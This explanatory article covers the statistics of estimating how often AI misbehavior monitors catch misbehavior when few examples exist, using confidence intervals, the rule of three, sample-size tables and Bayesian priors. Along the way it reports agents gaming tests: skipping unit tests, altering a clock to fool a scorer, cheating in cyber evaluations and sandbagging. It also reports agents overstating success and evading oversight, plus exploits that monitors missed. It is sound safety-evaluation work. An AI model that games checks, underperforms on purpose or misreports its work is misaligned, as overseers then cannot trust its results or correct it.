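# Statistical confidence in monitor catch rates estimated from few misbehavior examples

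## What a monitor's catch rate measures and why examples are scarce

A monitor scores an AI agent's work for signs of misbehavior and flags whatever scores at or above a set threshold. The agent is usually a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or calling other software. One complete run on a task is an episode. Misbehavior ranges from reward hacking, where the agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work, to deliberate sabotage. A monitor's catch rate, also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of misbehavior episodes that it flags. Developers estimate it by running the monitor on episodes they already know contain misbehavior. They often have only a few dozen of these, sometimes fewer, so the estimate is imprecise.

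The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, measured how often five leading models cheat in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system while staying within the rules of the task. A language-model monitor read the reasoning and actions of each run and labelled the runs that contained cheating. All five models tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI had checked the monitor against cheating examples that people had identified by hand, and it asked readers to treat the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. It did not publish how many examples it used or what share of them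 the monitor missed.

Without these two numbers, a reader cannot tell how far the reported rates fall below the true ones. If the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 90% of cheating runs, GPT-5.4's 67 detected runs would imply about 74 real ones. If it caught half, still with no false alarms, they would imply 134, or 28% of all runs. A catch rate of 90% would also be much less reliable if it were estimated from 10 examples rather than 200.

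### What monitors read

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) includes an example of reward hacking. An agent in training had to make a code repository pass its unit tests, automatic checks that the code works. In its written reasoning, the agent realized it could define a function that always skips, and noted that "this should skip all tests". It then added the function to the test configuration without repairing any of the code.

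An action monitor sees only what the agent did, here the edit to the configuration file. A reasoning-trace monitor also sees the agent's chain of thought, here the sentence that reveals the edit's purpose. Either monitor has enough evidence to catch this episode, but across its training runs OpenAI found the monitor far more effective when it could also read the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a broader OpenAI study, found the same in practical settings. The advantage depends on the agent writing its plan down and on the plan being hard to see in the actions. AISI found that models often did not reason about their cheating at all. Using *MALT* (2025), its dataset of agent transcripts, the independent evaluator METR found that hiding the reasoning from the monitor made little difference for reward hacking, which tends to be visible in the code, but a real difference for sandbagging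 (deliberate underperformance).

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than on its words or actions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues record the activations at one middle layer for many labelled texts, train a logistic regression or a small neural network to separate the two classes, and act when the score for a new text exceeds a threshold. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little cost, while a second language model of similar ability can double the total cost. Their probes are trained to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, but *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies the method to agents. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after misbehavior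 began than a language-model monitor did.

That last result is a rate per step, which is different from a rate per episode. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows the difference for false alarms. If steps are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of steps will wrongly flag 40% of innocent ten-step episodes. From here on, all rates are per episode.

### The four counts

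Every test of a monitor can be summarized by four counts. The counts below come from *Hacking or Just Failing?*, for which Kezendirane (2026) built a sandbox where a small agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score for the fraction completed. The agent can cheat by removing unfinished orders from its list or by marking orders complete without evidence. The monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave each episode a suspicion score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5.

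| | Misbehavior | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 14 | 44 | 58 |

The catch rate is 9/14, or 64%, and the miss rate is the remaining 36%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent episodes that the monitor flags, 1/44 or about 2%. Prevalence, the share of all episodes that are misbehavior, is 14/58 or 24%. The count of 14 depends on how misbehavior is defined. Kezendirane counted every attempt to cheat, but only 12 raised the score.

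Lowering the threshold moves episodes from the second row to the first in both columns, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Many evaluators therefore fix the false-alarm rate first. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, reports each monitor's catch rate at the threshold where it flags 2% of innocent episodes. Summary scores that cover all thresholds can be high even when a monitor fails at the threshold in use. Gao tested a probe that ranked unsafe runs above safe ones 92% of the time. At a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, the probe detected none of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

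Suppose an evaluator adds innocent episodes to Kezendirane's set until it holds 10,000, with the same 14 exploits among them. The left-hand column does not change. The extra episodes would let the evaluator estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but they add no information about how the monitor responds to misbehavior. The catch rate would still be estimated from 14 episodes, each of which accounts for about seven percentage points. METR had the same problem with its dataset of 10,919 transcripts, only 103 of which were natural examples of reward hacking, and it described its estimates of monitor performance as noisy for that reason.

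The extra episodes do change how likely a flag is to be correct. In the table, nine flags out of ten are correct. Among 10,000 episodes, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 227 false alarms alongside the same 9 catches, so only about 4% of flags would be correct. Low prevalence means that users must check many false alarms for each catch, and it also makes the monitor hard to test.

### Why examples are scarce

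Misbehavior is rare in most places where people have looked for it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched its own evaluation logs in late 2025. Across 498 coding tasks, it confirmed five in which OpenAI's o4-mini had passed by fitting its code to the tests, and two in which o3 had looked up a later version of the code. Neither method had worked for the other three models it checked. Failed attempts were much more common. Misbehavior is also rare in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of oversight and severe overstatement of success in about 2% each. At that rate, an evaluator would have to label about 2,500 sessions to collect 50 examples of one behavior.

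The most severe misbehavior is even rarer. METR found no unprompted examples of the most severe kinds of sandbagging. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review while searching for models that had reached the open internet, and did not find an incident from January until August. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give at least two possible causes of such scarcity. Training may have removed the behavior, or a deceptive model may misbehave only when it expects to escape notice. The number of known examples could be equally small in both cases, but a good catch rate matters far more in the second.

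Labelling is slow even when the episodes exist. For METR's dataset, contractors and staff read 2,690 runs and presumed another 8,229 benign without reading them. An estimated 6% of the unread runs are mislabelled. That is about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of natural reward hacks in the whole dataset, though some of them may not be reward hacks.

Reading a transcript may also fail to show how to label it. Kezendirane gives two scripted episodes that end with the same perfect score and the same half of the work correct. In one, the agent recorded all six orders honestly and made mistakes in three. In the other, it completed three and deleted the rest from its list. A program tells them apart by replaying the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the sandbox, restoring the deleted orders and recomputing the score, which falls to one half only for the agent that cheated. This requires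 an environment where every action can be rerun. Transluce worked from transcripts of real sessions and often could not see the full codebase, so it could not always judge how much a skipped test mattered.

Evaluators can prompt or train models to misbehave, but both methods have drawbacks. METR instructed models to underperform and obtained 1,505 runs with sandbagging-like behavior, but the agents kept mentioning the instruction in their reasoning, and METR had to use another model to edit these remarks out. Prompting for reward hacks did not work very well, and training yields more of them. For *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers rewarded models for hacking and collected between 232 and 428 hacks for each group of models on each benchmark. Samples of that size remove much of the statistical uncertainty that comes from having few examples, but a model trained to cheat may not resemble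 one that cheats unasked.

Deployment logs could in principle supply natural examples, but people mostly read the part that a monitor has already flagged. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement inside AI companies, in which monitors review the transcripts and human reviewers examine the activity that monitors flag. According to a security commentator's reading of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), human reviewers examine only about 50 episodes a week. Reviewing flagged activity fills in only the first row of the table, so a company that counted only the misbehavior it found this way would compute a catch rate of 100%, however much its monitor had missed.

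Episodes that a monitor misses are found some other way, if at all. METR came across a few obvious reward hacks that its monitors had missed. In one of the failures it published, an agent was supposed to speed up a program but instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

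### From the sample to the population

Kezendirane's monitor caught 9 of 14 exploits. That rate is exact for those 14 episodes, but it is uncertain as an estimate for the population, which is the wider set of exploits by the same agent in the same sandbox. The US standards agency NIST made the same distinction for benchmark scores in its *New Report* of February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the larger set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Claims about a monitor's catch rate are nearly always about performance on the population, like generalized accuracy.

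If the monitor's true catch rate were exactly 9/14 and Kezendirane repeatedly drew fresh sets of 14 independent exploits, about 95% of the sets would give between 6 and 12 catches, or measured rates of 43% to 86%. A confidence interval starts instead from the one observed set and gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced it. Kezendirane's 95% interval for the catch rate is 39% to 84%.

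The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, intervals built this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Saying that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate would also require a view of which catch rates were plausible beforehand. The figure applies only to episodes from the sampled population. Gao notes that a bound on false alarms holds for a new, independent innocent case from the same distribution, but gives no simultaneous guarantee across different task families or repeated redeployments. The same limits apply to a catch rate, where a new kind of exploit is often the main worry.

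A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A developer checking whether a monitor is good enough needs only the lower end, because a catch rate higher than expected does no harm. A one-sided lower bound puts the whole 5% chance of error at that end. For 9 catches in 14, the method that gives 39% as the lower end of the two-sided interval gives a one-sided lower bound of 43%, so the developer can report a catch rate of "at least 43%, with 95% confidence". For false alarms, the upper bound is the useful one.

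AISI's lower bounds, by contrast, apply to how often models cheat rather than how often the monitor catches them. They mean that the true amount of cheating probably exceeds the detected amount, with no confidence level attached. To put an upper bound on cheating too, AISI would need a lower bound on its monitor's catch rate, and how tight that bound was would depend on the number of hand-identified examples.

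## Confidence intervals for a catch rate and the number of examples they need

A confidence interval for a catch rate depends on the number of misbehavior episodes, the number the monitor caught, and the formula used to calculate the interval. The choice of formula hardly matters with thousands of episodes, but with 14 it can move the ends of the interval by several percentage points, and the most familiar formula sometimes gives an interval of zero width.

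### The binomial model

The standard formulas all start from the binomial model, which treats each episode like the toss of a biased coin. Write n for the number of misbehavior episodes in the test, X for the number the monitor catches, and p for its true catch rate. The chance of exactly k catches is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. If p is 0.9 and n is 14, for example, the monitor catches all 14 episodes in 23% of samples and 13 of them in 36%.

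The model assumes that episodes are independent, so the result for one gives no information about the result for another. It also assumes that every episode has the same probability p of being caught.

The assumption of one fixed catch probability can hold even though some exploits are blatant and others subtle, because the randomness can come from the choice of episodes. If an evaluator draws episodes at random from a population in which the monitor would catch 70%, each draw has a 70% chance of producing an episode that the monitor catches. This is true even for a monitor that gives the same verdict every time it reads the same transcript, as some may. The assumption fails if the population changes while the evaluator is collecting episodes, for example because the developer updates the agent halfway through.

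The independence assumption fails more often. Evaluators tend to generate many episodes from one way of misbehaving, and these carry less information than the same number of independent episodes would. The calculations below assume independence, so they describe the best case for a given number of episodes.

### Three intervals for the same 14 episodes

Kezendirane's study, the source of the four counts in the previous section, shows how far the formulas can differ. The agent, a small open-weight model called Llama 3.1 8B, attempted 60 episodes, each with four required orders, two irrelevant ones and a limit of 30 actions. Nobody prompted it to cheat. It tried one of the two known exploits in 14 episodes, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in 9. Kezendirane excluded the other two episodes because the agent tried only a third exploit, which was reserved for a separate test.

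Several monitors judged the same episodes. In the results below, each model received the task, the agent's final report, a full log of its actions, and a list of what each action changed. One prompt named the two forbidden actions and asked for a checklist of any that occurred. Another defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. For comparison, Kezendirane ran a short program with two rules that match the definitions of the known exploits.

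| Monitor | Caught | Honest failures flagged | Wald 95% | Wilson 95% | Clopper-Pearson 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, effect prompt | 4/14 | 0/35 | 5% to 52% | 12% to 55% | 8% to 58% |
| Gemini, effect prompt | 9/14 | 1/35 | 39% to 89% | 39% to 84% | 35% to 87% |
| Llama 8B, checklist prompt | 13/14 | 20/35 | 79% to 106% | 69% to 99% | 66% to 99.8% |
| Two-rule program | 14/14 | 1/35 | 100% to 100% | 78% to 100% | 77% to 100% |

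Kezendirane reports the Wilson interval for Gemini, and the other intervals follow from the counts.

The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks. It treats the measured rate, p̂ = X/n, as if it followed a normal curve around the true rate. The standard deviation of that curve is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p is unknown, the formula uses the measured rate in its place:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

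The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For Gemini, the formula gives 0.643 ± 0.251.

If the monitor catches every episode, 1 − p̂ is 0, so the term under the square root is also 0 and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. If the monitor catches nothing, the interval shrinks to 0% in the same way. Fourteen catches in a row are good evidence of a high catch rate, but they cannot show that the monitor will never miss. The substitution also causes the impossible 106% in the third row. With only one miss in the sample, the formula puts the same margin on both sides of 93%, although the catch rate cannot exceed 100%.

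The Wilson interval avoids the substitution. For each candidate value of p, the evaluator computes the standard deviation that this value would imply, and keeps the candidate if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard deviations:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

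(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

Since z² is about 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the catch rate the monitor would have had with two more catches and two more misses. For Gemini, this moves the centre from 64% to 61%. If the monitor catches everything, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 78% for 14 episodes. The interval extends that low because, if the true rate were 78%, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, which puts a perfect score just within the limit of about two standard deviations.

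The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. For 9 catches in 14 examples, the lower end of the 95% interval is 35.1%, the true catch rate at which the monitor would catch 9 or more in only 2.5% of samples. The upper end is 87.2%, the rate at which it would catch 9 or fewer in 2.5% of samples. Statisticians call the method exact because it involves no approximation, though its coverage is usually higher than 95%.

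### How often the intervals contain the true rate

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulation. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve in the Wald interval.) They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations), or 80,000 datasets in all. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the rate that had produced the data.

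With 100 observations, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller datasets. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the observed data thousands of times, also contained the true rate less often than its stated confidence. Like the Wald interval, it has zero width after a perfect score, since every resample of 14 catches is also 14 catches. The Wilson interval stayed close to its stated confidence at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that treated all rates as equally likely before seeing the data. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true rate more often than its stated confidence. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations, and accept the Wald interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

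These figures are averages over all true rates, so they overstate the Wald interval's coverage for a good monitor. Suppose the true catch rate is 90% and the evaluator has 14 episodes. In 23% of samples the monitor catches all 14, and the Wald interval contains only 100%, which misses the true rate. In another 1% the monitor catches so few that the whole interval lies below 90%. The Wald interval's coverage is therefore 76%, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval and 99% for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

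The Wald interval's coverage can fall as the sample grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its exact coverage for many sample sizes and true rates. With a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% for 17 observations but 91.9% for 40. With a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs to 94.5% at 591 observations and falls to 79.2% at 592. The formula is symmetric, so the same figures apply to a monitor that misses 0.5% of misbehavior. With 591 episodes, a sample with exactly one miss gives an interval that just includes the true rate. With 592, the interval is slightly narrower and excludes it. Such samples occur about 15% of the time, so coverage drops by about 15 percentage points.

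Many textbooks say that the Wald interval is safe when at least five successes and five failures are expected. Gemini's 9 catches and 5 misses would pass this check if it used observed counts. Brown and colleagues found such rules unreliable, and their case of 40 observations at a true rate of 50% passes easily, with 20 successes and 20 failures expected. Raising the nominal confidence level does not help either, since the nominal 99% Wald interval for 20 observations has an average coverage of 88.3%.

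For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists that coverage never fall below the stated level. In a comment printed with the article, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull also prefer the Wilson interval for practical work. Their shortcut is to add two successes and two failures to the data, then use the Wald formula. For Gemini, 9 of 14 becomes 11 of 18, which gives an interval of 39% to 84%, the same as Wilson to the nearest percentage point.

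A developer who wants to state that a monitor catches "at least" some share of misbehavior has good reason to insist on a method that guarantees its error rate. Brown and colleagues note that the skew of the binomial distribution can cause larger errors in one-sided bounds than in two-sided intervals, where errors on the two sides can offset each other. The lower bound of 43% for Gemini in the previous section is a one-sided Wilson bound, which is supposed to exceed the true catch rate no more than 5% of the time. But a monitor with a true catch rate of 42% would catch 9 or more of 14 exploits about 8% of the time, and the developer would then report a bound above the true rate. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is 39%, and its method keeps to the 5% limit whatever the true rate is.

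The Wilson interval also has a weakness at very high catch rates, but this one does little harm here. With 50 episodes and a true rate of 99.65%, its coverage is about 84%. When the monitor misses one or more episodes, the whole interval falls below the true rate, so a developer who relies on the lower end would be too cautious.

The Wilson interval summarizes the result of a small test well, but a safety claim is better based on the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. The Python library SciPy computes both. Its intervals are two-sided by default, so a user can get a one-sided 95% lower bound by requesting a 90% interval and taking its lower end. All lower bounds from here on are one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds.

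### Comparing two monitors on the same episodes

With the effect prompt, Llama 8B caught 4 of the 14 exploits and Gemini caught 9. Their Wilson intervals, 12% to 55% and 39% to 84%, overlap. That does not settle which monitor is better, because the intervals ignore the fact that both monitors judged the same episodes. Kezendirane reports that Gemini caught every exploit that Llama caught, plus five more:

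| | Llama caught | Llama missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini caught | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini missed | 0 | 5 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the episodes on which the monitors disagree, because the four exploits that both caught and the five that both missed do not favor either monitor. If the two monitors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all five disagreements favor Gemini would be (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. The two-sided p-value also counts the chance that all five favor the other monitor, so it is twice that, or 0.0625, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

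If an evaluator ignores the pairing and compares 9 of 14 with 4 of 14 as though they came from separate sets of episodes, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.13. Pairing helps because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between episodes. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about language models that answer the same questions. Publishing the result for each episode, as Kezendirane did, is therefore worthwhile, because readers can't run the paired test from the totals alone.

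Five disagreements cannot bring the p-value below 0.05, even when all five favor the same monitor. Six in the same direction give a p-value of 0.031. To tell two monitors apart, an evaluator therefore needs at least six episodes on which they differ, and more if those episodes do not all favor the same monitor. Two monitors that each miss 5% of misbehavior can differ on at most 10% of episodes, so six disagreements would take at least 60 episodes on average.

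The result is still fairly good evidence for Gemini. The measured advantage is 36 percentage points, with only one extra false alarm among the 35 honest failures. With the checklist prompt, Llama caught 13 exploits, more than Gemini did with either prompt, but it also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures.

Kezendirane set a pass criterion before the data existed instead of running significance tests. For each monitor, it estimated the chance that a random exploit attempt would get a higher suspicion score than a random honest failure with an inflated score. To pass, a monitor had to reach 0.70 on this measure and flag no more than 20% of honest failures. Gemini reached 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93) and Llama reached 0.64 (0.53 to 0.77). Both intervals include 0.70, so 14 exploits were too few to establish that Gemini is above the threshold or that Llama is below it.

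### When the monitor misses nothing

Developers would most like to report a test in which the monitor caught every episode. The lower bound is then easy to derive. If the true catch rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of n catches in a row is p^n. The lower bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

Any lower catch rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. For 14 episodes the bound is 81%.

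Doctors use the same calculation for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, derives it for surgeons and credits an approximation called the "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If none of n patients has had a complication, the true risk is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A monitor's misses correspond to complications, so if it catches all n examples, its catch rate is at least about 1 − 3/n, with the same confidence.

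| Episodes | Lower bound, no miss | Rule of three | Lower bound, one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| 14 | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| 30 | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 50 | 94% | 94% | 91% |

The rule is slightly pessimistic for small samples and very accurate with about 30 or more episodes. A single miss lowers the bound by 11 percentage points with 14 episodes and by 3 points with 50.

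Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none had a serious reaction. The upper bound on the risk is 1.8%. The known risk with the old agent was 0.15%, so the new agent could still have been 12 times as dangerous. Without using prior knowledge about such agents, an analyst would need about 2,000 patients with no serious reaction to show that the new agent was no worse.

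Several rows of the table match tests that Kezendirane ran. Gemini caught all 10 scripted examples of the two known exploits, which supports a catch rate of at least 74% for scripts of that kind. In a larger study with a different agent and a modified task, 300 episodes produced only four exploit attempts. Catching all four would have supported a catch rate of only 47% or more. This study ran five times as many episodes as a smaller study but produced fewer than a third as many examples.

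When a monitor flags no episodes, the same method gives an upper bound on its catch rate. In a further test, Kezendirane scripted 25 episodes of the third exploit, in which the agent completes extra orders to raise the completed fraction. Gemini flagged none of them. The upper bound on its catch rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11%, which is strong evidence that Gemini misses nearly all episodes from this script. Llama 8B, with the checklist prompt and without the list of changes, flagged all 25, for a lower bound of 89%. But each of its explanations said the agent had removed required orders, which had not happened, so the bound describes how often Llama flags such episodes for any reason. All 25 episodes also came from a single script, so they are nearly repeats of one episode.

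A bound of this kind would supply the upper limit missing from AISI's cheating study, described in the previous section. Suppose AISI had tested its monitor on 10 hand-identified examples and it had caught them all. The lower bound on the catch rate would then be 74%, so the 67 detected cheating runs of GPT-5.4 would imply at most about 90 real ones, or 19% of its runs. With 50 examples and no misses, the limit would fall to about 71, or 15%. This rough calculation assumes that the monitor raised no false alarms and that the hand-identified examples were typical of the rest. It also ignores chance variation in how many of the real cheating runs the monitor caught.

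### How many episodes a claim needs

An evaluator can use the same bound to calculate the number of episodes, n, needed to support a claimed catch rate, p. With no misses, p^n must be at most 0.05, so n is log(0.05) / log(p), rounded up. With one miss allowed, the chance of at most one miss, p^n + n × p^(n − 1) × (1 − p), must be at most 0.05. The last column below uses the 2% prevalence that Transluce found for severe evasion of oversight in real coding sessions.

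| Catch rate to show | Episodes, no miss | Episodes, one miss | Sessions to label at 2% prevalence, no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 14,950 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 149,750 |

Cutting the tolerated miss rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many episodes. A few dozen episodes can support a claimed catch rate of 90%, and about 60 can support 95%, but only if the monitor misses none. A claim of 99% needs hundreds of episodes.

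These are the smallest samples that could support each claim, and a good monitor may still fail the test. Suppose a developer wants to show a catch rate above 95%, and the monitor's true rate is 97%. The chance that it catches all 59 episodes is 0.97^59, or 17%, so the developer would fail to show that the rate is above 95% about five times out of six. A monitor with a true rate of 99% would pass 55% of the time, and the true rate must be about 99.6% for the chance of passing to reach 80%.

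A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the monitor is bad. If it catches 58 of 59 episodes, the lower bound is 92%, which may still be useful. Good monitors are more likely to pass larger tests that allow some misses, but their chances improve slowly as the tests grow. The monitor with a true rate of 97% would pass the 93-episode test, with one miss allowed, 23% of the time. A test of 124 episodes with two misses allowed gives the same protection against passing a monitor below 95%, and the 97% monitor would pass it 28% of the time. To give that monitor an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need roughly 600 episodes, because it takes many misses to distinguish a miss rate of 3% from one of 5%.

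If an evaluator sees one miss in the first 59 episodes and then collects 34 more to apply the 93-episode rule, the 5% error rate no longer holds. A monitor with a true catch rate of exactly 95% passes the first test 4.8% of the time. In another 2.6% of cases, it misses one of the first 59 episodes and none of the next 34, so its total chance of passing is about 7.5%. To keep the stated confidence, the evaluator has to choose the number of episodes and the permitted number of misses before the test begins, or use a design that accounts for the extra check.

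## Bayesian estimates and the influence of the prior

An evaluator needs a prior to state the probability that a particular monitor, having caught 30 out of 30 misbehavior episodes, has a catch rate above 90%. A confidence bound does not give that probability. The prior is a distribution that describes how plausible each catch rate was before the test. Bayesian statistics combines it with the test result to produce the posterior, an updated distribution for the catch rate. If the monitor missed nothing, the choice of prior can affect the posterior a great deal.

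### The beta-binomial update

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density at a catch rate p is proportional to the prior density at p multiplied by the probability of the observed result if p were the true rate. For X catches in n independent episodes, that probability is proportional to p^X × (1 − p)^(n − X). The usual choice of prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Multiplying the two adds their exponents:

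p^(a + X − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − X − 1)

The posterior is another beta distribution, Beta(*a* + *X*, *b* + *n* − *X*), so the evaluator adds the catches to *a* and the misses to *b*. Its mean is (*a* + *X*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), so the prior affects the estimate as if the monitor had made *a* catches and *b* misses in earlier, imaginary episodes. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all catch rates as equally likely and adds one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss. For Gemini's 9 catches in 14 episodes, it gives a mean of 10/16, or 62.5%.

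The prior counts as much as a + b imaginary episodes. When that sum is 20 and the test has 14 real episodes, the prior influences the mean more than the test does.

### Four priors for 30 catches in 30

Under a uniform prior, 30 catches in 30 give the posterior Beta(31, 1). The probability that the catch rate is below p is p^31, which equals 5% when p is 0.05^(1/31), or 0.908. So, given the prior, the catch rate is above 90.8% with 95% probability. The Clopper-Pearson bound for the same result is 0.05^(1/30), or 90.5%, so the two methods differ by the equivalent of one episode. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) found the same gap for accident-free driving, where the test distances required by the two methods differ by one mile.

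Other priors give different results. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another common choice for an evaluator who wants to assume little. The optimistic prior in the table has a mean of 95%, while the sceptical one has a mean of 50% and puts little probability on catch rates very close to 100%.

| Prior | Imaginary catches and misses | 95% probability that the rate is above | Probability that it exceeds 99% | Probability that it exceeds 99.9% |
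|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 2 and 2 | 86.4% | 4% | 0.05% |
| Uniform | 1 and 1 | 90.8% | 27% | 3% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 and 0.5 | 93.8% | 56% | 19% |
| Optimistic | 19 and 1 | 94.1% | 39% | 5% |

The lower bounds differ by less than eight percentage points, but the probability of a catch rate above 99.9% varies by a factor of nearly 400. The test can barely distinguish between very high rates. A monitor with a true rate of 99% would catch 30 examples in a row 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.9% would do so 97% of the time, so a perfect score should barely change the evaluator's belief about how likely one rate is relative to the other.

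After the clean test, the Jeffreys prior gives a higher probability of catch rates above 99% than the optimistic prior does, although it contains only one imaginary episode in total. Its density rises without limit near 0% and 100%, and the clean test removes the part near 0%. A prior meant to be neutral can therefore still influence the result. Zhao and colleagues warn that with few or no failures, conclusions become seriously sensitive to assumptions made for mathematical convenience.

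More data would bring the lower bounds closer together. If the monitor caught 300 of 300 examples, the bounds under the four priors would all lie between 98.4% and 99.4%.

### Predicting the next episodes

A developer may care more about whether the monitor will catch every misbehavior in some future period than about its catch rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) defines a model's reliability in this way, as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure.

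If the catch rate were known to be p, the chance of catching the next m episodes would be p^m. Since p is uncertain, the evaluator averages p^m over the posterior. After 30 catches in 30 with a uniform prior, the posterior density is 31 × p^30, so the average is

∫ p^m × 31 × p^30 dp = 31/(31 + m)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For the next 10 episodes this is 31/41, or about 76%. Someone who used the measured rate of 100% as if it were the true rate would predict 10 catches with certainty, and would make the same prediction for the next thousand. The Bayesian forecast falls to 51% for the next 30 episodes and 24% for the next 100.

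Using the posterior mean in place of the full posterior also gives the wrong answer, but errs in the other direction. The mean is 31/32, and (31/32)^100 is about 4%, compared with the correct 24%. The error arises because the same unknown catch rate applies to all 100 episodes. Most of the 24% comes from the possibility that this shared rate is very high.

A single miss lowers the forecast considerably. With a uniform prior, the chance of catching the next episode after one miss in n episodes is n/(n + 2), as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives. For 29 catches in 30 episodes, this is 94%, compared with 97% if there had been no miss. The chance of catching all of the next 10 drops from 76% to 57%.

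The forecast also depends on the prior. After the monitor has caught 30 of 30 examples, the chance that it catches all of the next 10 is 58% under the sceptical prior and 87% under the Jeffreys prior.

### Borrowing from earlier tests

The prior's imaginary episodes are easier to defend if they are based on real ones. An evaluator may have results for an earlier version of the monitor, for the same monitor on related tasks, or for its performance on another agent. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives an example from medicine in which the final trial of a treatment for recurrent gut infections formally incorporated data from an earlier trial. The FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

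It is hard to decide how much the old results should count. Ibrahim and Chen's power prior, which *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) analyzes, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For catches and misses, this multiplies both old counts by that power. A power of 0 discards the old data, and a power of 1 treats them as if they came from the new test.

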